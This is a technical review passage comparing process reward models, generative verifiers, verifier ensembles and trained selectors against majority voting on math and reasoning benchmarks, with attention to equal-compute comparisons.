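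Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. They checked solutions with correct answers by hand and found many with such steps, and more on harder tests. A strict process reward model gives these solutions low scores, which is good verification but may cause best-of-N to pass over a correct answer. They also found that four public process reward models gave their lowest step score to the final step in over 40% of solutions, so the models were in effect scoring the answer more than the reasoning. The team therefore warns against evaluating a process reward model by best-of-N alone, although best-of-N is still the relevant measure when the model is used to choose an answer.

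### Two papers from June 2026

A general-purpose language model can also score solutions without being trained as a verifier. In *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, Chegini and Feizi (2026) generated solutions with Qwen2.5-1.5B and scored each one by the average log-probability that Qwen2.5-32B assigned to its tokens. Best-of-N with this score beat majority voting on GSM8K but lost to it on MATH500.

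| Test and rule | 8 samples | 16 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, majority vote | 74.0 | 77.7 | 79.7 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | 79.6 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| GSM8K, coverage | 88.6 | 92.7 | 95.1 |
| MATH500, majority vote | 56.6 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| MATH500, best-of-N | 55.8 | 53.4 | 52.6 |
| MATH500, coverage | 71.0 | 78.6 | 83.8 |

On GSM8K, best-of-N's lead over the vote shrank from 5.6 points to 1.0. On MATH500, more samples raised the vote's accuracy but lowered that of best-of-N, which ended slightly below the 52.8% of a single greedy answer. Results were similar when a 70B Llama model scored answers from a 1B Llama model. Best-of-N stayed ahead on GSM8K, but on MATH500 it led with 8 samples and trailed with 16 and 32. When Qwen2.5-72B scored 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, best-of-N averaged 55.7% over five tests, compared with 60.1% for the vote.

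Chegini and Feizi argue that a small model starts down a wrong path early, so scoring its finished solutions comes too late to help. This can't explain most of the loss on MATH500, because 83.8% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32, but the 32B model picked a correct one on only 52.6%. A bias toward length may be a better explanation. Chegini and Feizi found that the larger model gives longer reasoning steps a higher average probability, even after correcting for length. If the same is true of whole solutions, the highest score will often go to a long solution rather than a correct one, and a larger pool contains more long solutions.

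In the proposed method, the larger model chooses among short pieces of text while the small model is still writing. This reached 68.8% on MATH500 with 32 candidates at each point, and Qwen's 72B process reward model reached 69.8% when it guided the writing in a similar way. Both beat majority voting, which reached 63.0%. But guiding the writing changes which solutions the small model produces, so these figures don't show how well either guiding model would pick from a set of finished solutions.

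Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, trained a verifier on a different quantity, the help that the beginning of a solution gives to another model. Let q(x, p) be the chance that a small "student" model solves problem x when it continues from the partial solution p, and q(x, ∅) its chance when it starts from nothing. The gain is

g(x, p) = q(x, p) − q(x, ∅)

If a student solves a problem in two of eight attempts unaided and in six of eight after reading a partial solution, the gain is 0.5. Zhou and colleagues averaged the standardised gains of six students and used the averages to make 280,000 comparisons between partial solutions to the same problem. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to predict which partial solution in each pair was more helpful. The two successful objectives of Yuan and colleagues also used pairs from the same problem.

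They tested best-of-N with up to 128 samples from each of four generators, on MATH500, AIME 2025 and a set of Chinese university entrance questions. They report that their verifier had the best or nearly the best accuracy throughout, with the clearest advantage in large pools, where the vote had often levelled off. Another method was therefore ahead in places, and they describe the AIME results as noisy. The size of the lead over the vote is uncertain because they chart the results without listing the scores.

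They measured how high the best-ranked wrong solution and how low the worst-ranked correct solution came in each pool, which bears directly on the top of the score range. Their verifier did better on both measures than a standard process reward model and two other trained verifiers. They built all four on the same base model, so the differences come from the training data and objectives.

The standard process reward model was much less accurate with 100 candidates than with 4 when used in beam search, where a verifier repeatedly scores unfinished solutions and only the highest-scoring ones continue. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, its accuracy was 43.2% with 4 candidates, 44.0% with 8, 40.0% with 20 and 23.0% with 100. The new verifier's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 73.6% over the same range. Beam search selects for high scores in every round, which gives a verifier's mistakes more chances to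 accumulate than in best-of-N, so the standard model's accuracy would probably decline less under best-of-N.

### Combining many weak verifiers

If different verifiers overrate different wrong solutions, combining them should remove wrong solutions from the top of the score range. Suppose a verifier approves 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. Its approval doubles the odds that a solution is correct. If six such verifiers made independent errors, approval by all six would multiply the odds by 64, more than the factor of 44 that best-of-N needed for 95% accuracy in the earlier example.

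Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver on this principle. It uses 33 openly available reward models and prompted language models, turns each score into an approval or a rejection, discards the least useful verifiers, and combines the rest with Bayes' rule:

Pr(correct | s₁, …, sₘ) = Pr(correct) · Πₖ Pr(sₖ | correct) / Pr(s₁, …, sₘ)

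The rule needs to know how often each verifier approves correct and wrong solutions, which normally takes a large set of labelled answers. Weaver infers these rates from how often the verifiers agree. Let c be the share of solutions that are correct, aᵢ the rate at which verifier i approves correct solutions, and bᵢ the rate at which it approves wrong ones. If two verifiers err independently, both approve a solution with probability

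c·aᵢ·aⱼ + (1 − c)·bᵢ·bⱼ

Every pair of verifiers gives such an equation, and the system chooses the rates that best fit all of these equations. It estimates c from labels on about 1% of the test problems.

With 100 solutions per problem from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver averaged 87.7% over four tests, compared with 72.2% for the majority vote. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report the difference as "15.5%", but it is 15.5 percentage points, or a relative improvement of about 21%. Elsewhere in the paper they give Weaver's average advantage over the vote as 13.5% and 12.3%. Three of the four tests are multiple-choice. On MATH500, the only one made up of mathematics problems with open answers, Weaver led by 10.4 points.

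| Rule, 100 samples per problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| First sample only | 78.0 |
| Naive average of ten leading reward models | 75.4 |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 78.2 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 |
| Weaver | 93.4 |
| Coverage | 98.6 |

The single reward model ranked first on RewardBench, a general ranking of reward models, but did hardly better than taking the first sample. A plain average of the ten leading models did worse than the first sample. Simply adding verifiers did not help, so Weaver's result depends on its weights and filtering. Large verifiers mattered less, since Weaver scored 80.0% on MATH500, against 69.0% for the vote, with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and no verifier above 8 billion parameters.

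There is a serious doubt about these figures because they may rely on an answer key. To improve their estimates, Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe grouping problems by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect solutions, which can't be known without a key, and fitting a separate model to each group. If the reported scores depend on this grouping, some of the lead over the vote comes from information that a user with new questions would not have. The assumption of independent errors is also partly false, and they found that each additional verifier helped less because the verifiers' biases on hard problems overlapped.

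Running the verifiers also takes a lot of compute, about 35 exaFLOPs (35 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) for the 100 solutions to one problem. A 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate their combined score kept about 98% of the performance on GPQA Diamond while using a small fraction of that compute.

### What separates wins from losses

Larger verifiers do better, but only after suitable training. Increasing the size of the Qwen team's new models from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised their average score by 1.7 points. But a 7B verifier with good mathematical training beat the vote, while the 70B model that led RewardBench scored 4.8 points below the vote on MATH500. Untrained scorers with 32 and 72 billion parameters also lost to the vote. Whether a verifier judges steps or outcomes seems to matter less than it did for Lightman and colleagues, since Qwen's two 72B models, one of each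 kind, were only 0.4 points apart.

A verifier also does better when its training solutions resemble the ones it has to judge. The Qwen team trained one model on Math-Shepherd's public data and another on solutions from Qwen's own mathematics models, both with Monte Carlo labels. The second model had a higher average score, 65.9% against 64.3%, but still did not beat majority voting. Its dataset was also about twice as large, so the gain can't all be credited to the closer match.

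The strength of the generator relative to the verifier may matter as much. Yuan and colleagues trained their DPO verifier on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B. Going from 4 to 64 samples improved its accuracy by 10.2 points on solutions from the weaker Mistral-7B, by 3.0 points on those from Llama-3.1-8B, and by only 0.4 points on those from the 70B model, probably because a stronger model's wrong solutions are more convincing. However, Zhou and colleagues found that their 4B verifier kept improving with larger pools from Qwen2.5-32B.

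Hard tests widen the difference between good and bad verifiers. On GSM8K, seven of the nine losing models in the Qwen comparison beat the vote by 0.2 to 0.6 points, but all nine lost on Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and MMLU STEM. By contrast, the lead of Qwen's 72B process reward model over the vote grew from 0.9 points on GSM8K to 3.7 on OlympiadBench and 7.3 on MMLU STEM. Only 1.4% of GSM8K problems had a correct solution that lost the vote, so no verifier could gain much there. A harder test leaves more room for improvement but needs a more selective verifier, as the formula for large N implies. These results don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of familiarity, because many public verifiers were trained on GSM8K and MATH problems.

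Drawing more samples does not have a consistent effect on best-of-N. Accuracy kept improving up to 1,860 samples with the verifier of Lightman and colleagues, peaked near 400 with that of Cobbe and colleagues, and declined from 8 samples onwards when Chegini and Feizi used an untrained scorer on MATH500. Brown and colleagues saw best-of-N level off with ArmoRM, and Montgomery and colleagues also found it below the vote. On samples from the 70B generator, the KTO verifier of Yuan and colleagues scored 72.6% with four samples, the best of any verifier they tested, and 67.0% with sixteen, one of the worst. A lead over the vote at one value of N is therefore weak evidence of a lead at a larger one, and a test of a new verifier should plot both best-of-N and the vote up to the largest N that anyone intends to use.

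## Generative verifiers against the vote at equal compute

A discriminative verifier reads each solution once, so best-of-N with such a verifier usually takes little more compute than a majority vote over the same samples. A generative verifier writes at least one critique of each solution, and often many, and a critique can be longer than the solution. Majority voting could use that compute to sample many more solutions, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same total compute.

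### From prompt to score

The verifier's prompt contains the problem and one candidate solution. A model trained for the task needs little more than the heading "Verification:" after them, while a general-purpose model also gets instructions. Singhi and colleagues told theirs to act as a teacher, check the solution step by step, and end by answering Yes or No to whether the answer is correct. The solution's score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over V separately sampled critiques.

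*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang et al., Google DeepMind) gives an example in which Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The problem asks what percentage of her time she spent editing. The candidate solution found the correct total of 7.5 hours but divided 90 by 7.5 without converting minutes to hours, and answered 12%. A discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.84. The generative verifier wrote a critique that identified the unit error, calculated the correct answer of 20%, and ended with "No". The average score over 32 critiques was 0.25, so some of the others must have given "Yes" a substantial probability. A verdict based on a single critique would therefore have depended partly on which one was sampled.

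The critiques used to train a generative verifier usually come from another model. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.0 Pro a reference solution, which makes errors easier to find, had it write the critiques, and kept only those with correct verdicts. The trained verifier works without a reference solution. Singhi and colleagues used the same method with GPT-4o as the teacher. They drew four solutions to each of 7,500 MATH training problems, collected four critiques of each solution, and balanced the Yes and No verdicts.

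### What the 2024 comparison held equal

Zhang and colleagues reported that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 verifier picked among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro. A verifier trained only on grade-school problems raised accuracy on MATH500 from 28% to 44.6%, and on a set of abstract algebra questions from 37.9% to 53.5%. The lower figures are for a single sample, so these gains include whatever a majority vote would have added. Zhang and colleagues also plotted majority voting on MATH500, and their verifier beat it at the same number of solutions.

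Every method in the comparison chose from the same solutions and only the selection rule changed, which is a sound way to test which verifier judges better. The trained generative verifier needed about five solutions per MATH500 problem to match the accuracy a discriminative verifier reached with 32, or 6.4 times fewer. But at the default 32 critiques per solution, five solutions require 160 critiques, whereas the discriminative verifier needs only 32 short passes. Applied to all 32 solutions, the generative verifier writes 1,024 critiques for one problem. The generator was probably the larger model, so a critique may have taken less compute than a solution, but the comparison did not count the compute used for critiques.

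### Counting the critiques

Singhi and colleagues put solutions and critiques on one scale. A language model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for every token it writes. Suppose that it writes S solutions of T tokens each and V critiques of every solution, and that a critique is L times as long as a solution. The total is

2P · (S·T + S·V·L·T) = 2PT · S(1 + LV)

The factor 2PT is the cost of one solution. Dividing by it gives the cost in units of one solution:

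C = S(1 + LV)

A majority vote has no critiques, so V is zero and its compute is S. With 8 solutions, 32 critiques of each and critiques twice as long as solutions, the verifier uses 8 × (1 + 64) = 520 units, 512 of them for critiques. A vote over 520 samples would use the same compute. In Singhi and colleagues' main experiment, the vote stopped improving at around 128 samples, so voting reached its best result with about a quarter of that compute.

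The formula makes simplifications that affect the exact multiples. It assumes that one model, or two of the same size, generates and verifies the solutions. If the verifier is smaller, L should be multiplied by the ratio of the verifier's size to the generator's. The formula also leaves out the compute used to read the solutions. Singhi and colleagues set L from the limits on output length, which were 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a critique by a fine-tuned verifier, rather than from measured lengths. If the critiques in the example were no longer than the solutions, the compute would fall to 264 units.

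The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, with up to 256 solutions per problem and 32 critiques per solution. A fine-tuned version of the same model wrote the critiques. The verifier matched the vote's accuracy with a quarter as many solutions but 8 times as much compute. It needed 128 times as much compute as the vote to improve on the vote's best accuracy by 3.8%.

These multiples come from different points on the curves. A solution with 32 critiques takes 65 units of compute, so a quarter as many solutions as the vote would still take about 16 times as much compute. The figure of 8 must therefore come from fewer critiques or from another level of accuracy. If the vote levels off at 128 samples, the figure of 128 corresponds to about 16,400 units, close to the 16,640 used by the largest configuration, 256 solutions with 32 critiques each. The verifier might have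 improved further with more compute.

Singhi and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and tests. Each multiple in the table is the verifier's compute divided by the compute the vote needed to reach its own best accuracy.

| Model, as both solver and verifier | Test | Compute to match the vote | Largest reported gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
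| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, verifier fine-tuned on MATH | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier | GPQA Diamond | not stated | 2.5% | 256× |

The pattern was the same for QwQ-32B as for the older models. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model trained to check and revise its work at length before answering, and its solutions and critiques could each be up to 32,768 tokens long.

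The individual gains are small for tests of this size. If they are percentage points, 3.8 points on 128 MATH problems is about five problems, 2.5 points on the 64 GPQA questions is fewer than two, and 2.5 points on AIME 2025 is less than one. Singhi and colleagues average over many subsets of the solutions, which makes the estimates more stable but doesn't add problems. The ordering is better supported than any single gain, because in every combination the vote was ahead at small budgets and the verifier was ahead at large ones.

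### Where critiques are worth their cost

Once the vote has levelled off, drawing more samples gains nothing, but a verifier can still solve some of the problems the vote gets wrong. At large budgets, someone who has to keep the same model must therefore either generate critiques, even at 128 times the compute, or leave those problems unsolved.

The fine-tuned Llama verifier of Singhi and colleagues had its largest gains over the vote on the hardest MATH problems, those at level 5 of 5. The relative improvement there was up to 30%, which would, for example, raise an accuracy of 40% to 52%.

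On AIME 2024, the same kind of verifier almost doubled the vote's score at 256 times the compute, although it was trained only on problems from the easier MATH set. This is good evidence that verification skill carries over to harder problems, but the vote's score was low to begin with. In a separate experiment with the same Llama model, *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported that a five-sample vote solved two of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (6.7%), and doubling a score like that takes only two or three more correct answers.

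Better critiques would reduce the compute that verification needs. Singhi and colleagues found that their verifiers usually needed at least 32 critiques per solution to be competitive, which suggests that individual critiques are unreliable. Their fine-tuned Llama verifier matched the accuracy of the same model merely prompted to check solutions, with up to 16 times less compute. This saving is relative to the prompted verifier, so it can't be compared with the multiples for the vote, but it does show how much the compute depends on V. If a better verifier needed 4 critiques instead of 32, the example above would take 72 units of compute instead of 520. The strength of the prompted verifier is hard to judge, because the paper's appendix prints the prompt for writing solutions where it should give the verifier's prompt for MATH, presumably by mistake.

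Repeating the same kind of critique may also be a poor use of tokens. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares averaging over repeated verdicts with a structured check, which splits a solution into parts, proposes specific errors, and tests whether each one is real. On a set of Putnam competition problems, both methods could use about 128,000 tokens per solution and had to accept at least 95% of the correct solutions. Averaging verdicts caught 41.4% of the wrong solutions, while the structured check caught 86.2%, or 94.8% with a specially trained model for the final step. The comparison uses the best setting for each budget, chosen after the results were known. This inflates both methods' scores, but the difference is too large for that to explain it. Majority voting is not an alternative on these problems because the solutions are often proofs with no final answer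 to count.

With a moderate compute budget, one can also combine a vote with a discriminative verifier, which takes little compute to run. Montgomery and colleagues found that this combination beat generative verification on AIME 2025 at budgets below about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations.

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own answer also takes extra compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested two well-known methods of this kind, Self-Refine and Reflexion, on models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that they did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

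### Dividing a budget between solutions and critiques

A user who does pay for critiques has to choose between more solutions and more critiques of each. With too few solutions, the pool may not contain a correct one, and with too few critiques, the verifier may not recognise it. Singhi and colleagues measured accuracy for many combinations of the two, found the best combination at each budget C, and fitted power laws to the results. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B verifier on MATH, the best numbers grew as

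S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

When the budget grows tenfold, the number of solutions should therefore grow about 3.7 times and the number of critiques per solution about 2.5 times. For example, if the best split at some budget were 8 solutions with 8 critiques each, the best at ten times that budget would be about 30 solutions with 20 critiques each. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. When V is large, the compute used is almost proportional to S × V, so each pair of exponents should add up to about 1. The actual sums are 0.96, 1.07 and 1.12, and their distance from 1 is a rough measure of the error in the fits.

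Singhi and colleagues conclude that the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of critiques. The ratio of the exponents for Qwen is 2.3, which is above that range. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) rejects fixed rules of this kind because in its experiments the best split of compute changed with the budget, the models and the verifier. It recommends measuring how often a verifier accepts correct and wrong solutions before choosing a split.

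### A verifier that can decline to answer

A system can also use a verifier to withhold doubtful answers. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested one such system, Theoria. One model solves the problem and another rewrites the answer as a chain of small steps, each justified by a citation, a computation or something given in the problem. Other models judge the steps. If they object, the system tries to repair the chain. It finally certifies the answer or declines to give one. Such a system can be described by the share of attempts it answers and by its precision, which is the share of those answers that are correct.

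On 100 GPQA questions, each attempted three times, the strongest configuration used Qwen3-14B as the solver and judge, and gpt-oss-20b as the rewriter. The solver's first answer was right 56.3% of the time. The system answered 105 of the 300 attempts (35%), and 92 of those answers were correct, a precision of 87.6%. On AIME 2025, its precision was 94.7%, but it answered only 19 of 90 attempts. On a sample of MATH500, the solver was right 96.7% of the time. The system raised precision to 98.5% but declined or failed on 13% of attempts.

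Much of the rise on GPQA could come from leaving out the harder questions, which a vote can also do by answering only when enough samples agree. Gupta and colleagues compared the verification system with voting at matched compute. Per problem, the system generated 44,761 tokens and read 71,628, while one ordinary solution required generating 5,284 and reading 795. The system therefore used as many tokens as 8.5 solutions counting only generated tokens, and as many as 19 counting all tokens. The researchers therefore ran votes over 8 and 19 samples.

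| Method on GPQA | Share answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step verification | 35% | 87.6% |
| 8 samples, all must give the same answer | 35% | 82.9% |
| 19 samples, all that give an answer must agree | 47% | 85.1% |
| 30 samples, all must give the same answer or nearly so | 35% | 82.9% |
| 30 samples, all that give an answer must agree | 41% | 92.7% |

At the matched budget of 8 samples, the vote got 29 of 35 answers right, and the verifier's precision was 4.8 points higher. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −8.2 to +18.5 points, so the experiment doesn't show which method is more precise. The marking also differed. A program could check the vote's answers, which were option letters, but a language model marked the verifier's 105 answers, and 33 of those had no independent check.

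The vote over 30 samples has the best result in the table, but it used 1.6 times as many total tokens as the verifier and 3.5 times as many written tokens. Its advantage also depends on how to count the 424 of 3,000 samples that contained no readable answer, mostly because they were empty. The 30-sample vote beats the verifier on both measures if these samples are ignored, but does no better than the 8-sample vote if they count as disagreement.

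Many of the system's refusals came from technical failures rather than judgments. In the three GPQA runs, 112 of the 300 attempts ended because the software failed to finish, and another 83 ended in a recorded refusal. In a separate diagnostic run with a weaker configuration, 67 of 88 completed problems never reached a judge, mostly because the rewriting model failed to produce a valid chain. A system with fewer such failures would answer more questions, but its precision is unknown. The experiment therefore tests this particular system more than step-by-step checking in general.

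Unlike a vote, the verifier returns an argument that a reader can inspect. But when Gupta and colleagues had an outside model check the 105 certified arguments without the answer key, it accepted only 71, or 67.6%. It rejected 25 arguments that supported correct answers. No human checked these verdicts, so some of the rejections may be the outside model's mistakes.

### Models that read all the candidates together

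Most of the compute in S(1 + LV) goes to critiquing each solution separately. A selector that reads all the candidates in one prompt generates its reasoning only once, so the compute for that reasoning isn't multiplied by the number of solutions. It can also compare the solutions and count how many agree, which a verifier given only one solution cannot do.

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained such a selector from Qwen3-1.7B. The prompt lists the problem and the numbered solutions, and the model reasons about them and ends with the number of the best one. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, and they rewarded correct choices. The training set had 37,000 mathematics problems that the small model usually got wrong. Each prompt held 2 to 16 solutions,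 and at least one but no more than half were correct. A selector that always followed the majority would have done badly on this set.

The tests used eight solutions per problem from Qwen3 models of three sizes, on problems from two years of AIME and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Generator and rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, majority vote | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 |
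| 1.7B, trained selector | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 |
| 1.7B, coverage | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| 4B, majority vote | 80.0 | 72.6 | 50.0 |
| 4B, trained selector | 80.8 | 73.3 | 55.4 |
| 4B, coverage | 86.7 | 83.3 | 60.0 |
| 8B, majority vote | 83.8 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| 8B, trained selector | 85.8 | 78.3 | 56.3 |
| 8B, coverage | 90.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

The selector beat the vote in all nine comparisons. On AIME it led by only 0.7 to 2.0 points, in each case less than the variation that Toshniwal and colleagues report between runs of the selector. On HMMT it led by 5.4 to 11.3 points, well beyond that variation. With the 8B generator, the selector solved almost every HMMT problem for which a correct solution was available.

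The result depended on training. Without it, the same 1.7B model, given the same prompt, scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 with the smallest generator, about 15 points below the vote. The kind of training also mattered. A version trained to select programs scored below the vote in eight of the nine mathematics comparisons. Toshniwal and colleagues also tested both trained versions on programming problems, where there are no matching answers to count.

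These comparisons give each method eight solutions but don't count the selector's own compute, which is moderate. A model performs about as many operations on a token it reads as on one it writes. If the selector is the same size as the generator and its reasoning is about as long as one solution, writing that reasoning takes as much compute as generating one more solution, and reading the candidates takes as much as generating at most eight more. A fair comparison would then use a vote over 9 to 17 samples instead of 8, and fewer with the larger generators. The selector's small leads on AIME might disappear against that larger vote, but its leads on HMMT would probably remain, especially with the 1.7B generator, where voting over eight samples did no better than a single sample.

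The Sample Set Aggregator of Qi and colleagues also reads the candidates together, but it writes a final answer instead of choosing one of them. Qi and colleagues trained versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, also by reinforcement learning, on sets of five solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. With five solutions from a 7B Qwen model, the 3B aggregator averaged 56.1% over five mathematics tests, compared with 49.7% for the vote and 53.0% for a 7B process reward model from the Qwen team. With solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, which were not used in its training, it averaged 42.0%, compared with 39.5% for the vote and 43.4% for the process reward model.

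Prompting alone again did worse than the vote. An untrained 3B Qwen model that read the same five solutions and chose the most consistent answer averaged 28.7%, and an untrained 7B model averaged 43.8%.

Qi and colleagues matched compute only against reasoning models that write one long solution, not against the vote. The mismatch with the vote is small, though, because the aggregator almost stopped writing out its reasoning during training, so most of its compute goes to reading. A 3B aggregator reading five solutions from a 7B model uses about as much compute as the 7B model needs to generate two more, so the fair comparison is a vote over seven samples. The 0.5B version uses about a third of the compute needed to generate one solution, and it still averaged 54.7%, five points above the vote. Of the results on generative selection, this comes closest to beating the vote at equal compute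 and a small budget.

Part of the lead may have little to do with judging solutions. In an error analysis, Qi and colleagues found that the 3B aggregator gave correct answers to 3.6% of MATH problems and 4.9% of olympiad problems for which no candidate seemed to contain the right answer. When they looked at these cases, most of the candidates did contain it, but in a format the software failed to extract. A model that reads the text can recover such answers, which are lost in a vote. Better extraction would help the vote and narrow a lead of almost nine points on each of these tests. It is unclear by how much, because accuracy on MATH is 79.2% in the error analysis but 76.8% in the main results.

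The aggregator also performed worse with more candidates, such as twenty. Qi and colleagues suggest this is because small models handle long inputs poorly. Neither a vote nor a verifier that reads one solution at a time has this limit.

### Frontier models in 2026

A search of preprints found no test that compares a generative verifier with a majority vote at equal compute on the leading models of 2026. The models in the experiments above have at most 70 billion parameters, and most date from 2024 or 2025.

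The closest evidence is from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scored its own candidate solutions. With twelve candidates per problem, best-of-N using these scores did worse than the vote on five of seven tests, tied on one, and did better by 0.1 points on the other. On OlympiadBench it scored 62.2% and the vote 65.4%. The comparison didn't count the compute used for scoring, and counting it would probably have put the verifier further behind. However, the model wasn't trained as a verifier, and the set-up seems to have lowered its performance. Its vote scored only 33.3% on GPQA, where the much smaller Qwen3-14B scored 56.3% with a single answer in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

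Liu got better results by asking other models to solve the problem themselves. When Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each voted once, choosing the candidate that matched their most common answer was correct on 72.6% of OlympiadBench problems. Part of this lead may come from panel members that are stronger than the generator.

On easier tests, any selector can add little to the accuracy of frontier models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models the American law school admission test five times. On an official test of 77 questions, the frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of the questions. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected GPT-5's first answer on only 18. When these models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option in all five samples, so neither voting nor a verifier could have selected the correct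 answer.

Frontier models are fairly good judges of individual solutions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on correct proofs and on flawed ones, and found that it ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each model is equally accurate on both kinds of proof, one approval from Qwen multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by about 3, and one from Gemini by about 7. Gemini would need fewer critiques per solution, but each would take more compute. The study did not test whether either model could pick answers better than a majority vote.

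A model that judges answers well can often solve the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compared these two uses of a verifier on questions about videos. Where the vote was already close to the best accuracy possible with the candidate answers, verification did not help and sometimes did significant harm. In other cases the verifier was more accurate when it answered the question directly, which also took less compute because it did not have to read the candidates. Verification was worth the compute only when the vote left room for improvement and the verifier was clearly stronger than the generator and came from a different model family.

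## When a verifier overrules the vote

A verifier that picks the same answer as the majority vote leaves accuracy unchanged, so its whole effect comes from overrides. Suppose a method makes O overrides in N cases, with R rescues (wrong answers turned right) and D regressions (right answers turned wrong). The remaining overrides replace one wrong answer with another. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, write the change in accuracy as

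ΔA = (R − D) / N = (O/N) · (R/O − D/O)

The second form separates how often a method overrides the vote from how those overrides turn out. For example, 40 overrides in 1,000 cases, with 20 rescues (wrong answers corrected) and 12 regressions (correct answers lost), raise accuracy by 0.8 points. Eight rescues and no regressions give the same gain, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

### What perfect selection could add

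Ma and Zhang used 150 questions, 30 from each of five mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. They tested three open reasoning models: an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. The baseline was a vote over 16 solutions per question, which they repeated with three separate sets of solutions.

Averaged over the three models, the vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer was among the 16 solutions in 87.7%. Perfect selection would therefore add 9.3 points. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present only 43% of the time (95% interval, 32% to 56%).

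As in the Qwen team's best-of-8 tests, a selector could lose far more correct answers than it could gain by overruling the vote. For every problem where the vote was wrong but at least one sampled answer was correct, there were more than eight where the vote was already correct.

### Eight new answers against sixteen votes

A method that produces new answers can find one that the original solutions lack. Ma and Zhang collected eight further answers per question and overrode the vote only when at least k of the eight agreed on a different answer, with k from 5 to 8. The answers came from one of three sources:

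- more solutions from the same model
- Python programs that the same model wrote and the researchers ran
- solutions from another model, the helper

The programs had to compute the answer, for example by exhaustive search or exact arithmetic, and Ma and Zhang discarded any that merely printed a number.

The table gives rescues and regressions per 100 cases, in that order.

| Source of the eight answers | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
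|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more solutions | 0.8 / under 0.1 | 0.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | 2.8 / 0.7 | 2.6 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 | 1.7 / 0 |
| More accurate helper | 9.0 / 0.4 | 5.3 / 0.2 | 3.4 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.2 |
| Less accurate helper | 1.2 / 2.4 | 0.9 / 1.6 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0 |

Ma and Zhang state some of these rates and chart the others. The rates they don't state follow from their net gains and override rates, and a few could be off by about 0.1.

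More solutions from the same model rarely changed the outcome. When the vote was wrong and at least five of the eight new solutions had to agree, they fell short of that threshold in 60% of cases, confirmed the wrong answer in 31%, and overrode it in only 4.5%. This is expected, because the new solutions come from the same distribution as the original ones. If a model gives the correct answer 35% of the time and a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, at least five of eight new solutions will agree on the correct answer only about 11% of the time.

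Executed programs produced more rescues than regressions at every threshold. Raising the threshold from five to six agreeing programs removed all the regressions but few of the rescues, so the net gain rose from 2.15 to 2.59 points. When all eight had to agree, 67% of the wrong votes stood because at least one program gave no usable answer.

Running the programs may add information that the model can't supply by reasoning alone. In an earlier test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang compared running the model's programs with asking it to predict their outputs. Running them led to 15 overrides and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions led to no overrides. But the 15 overrides came from only five distinct questions.

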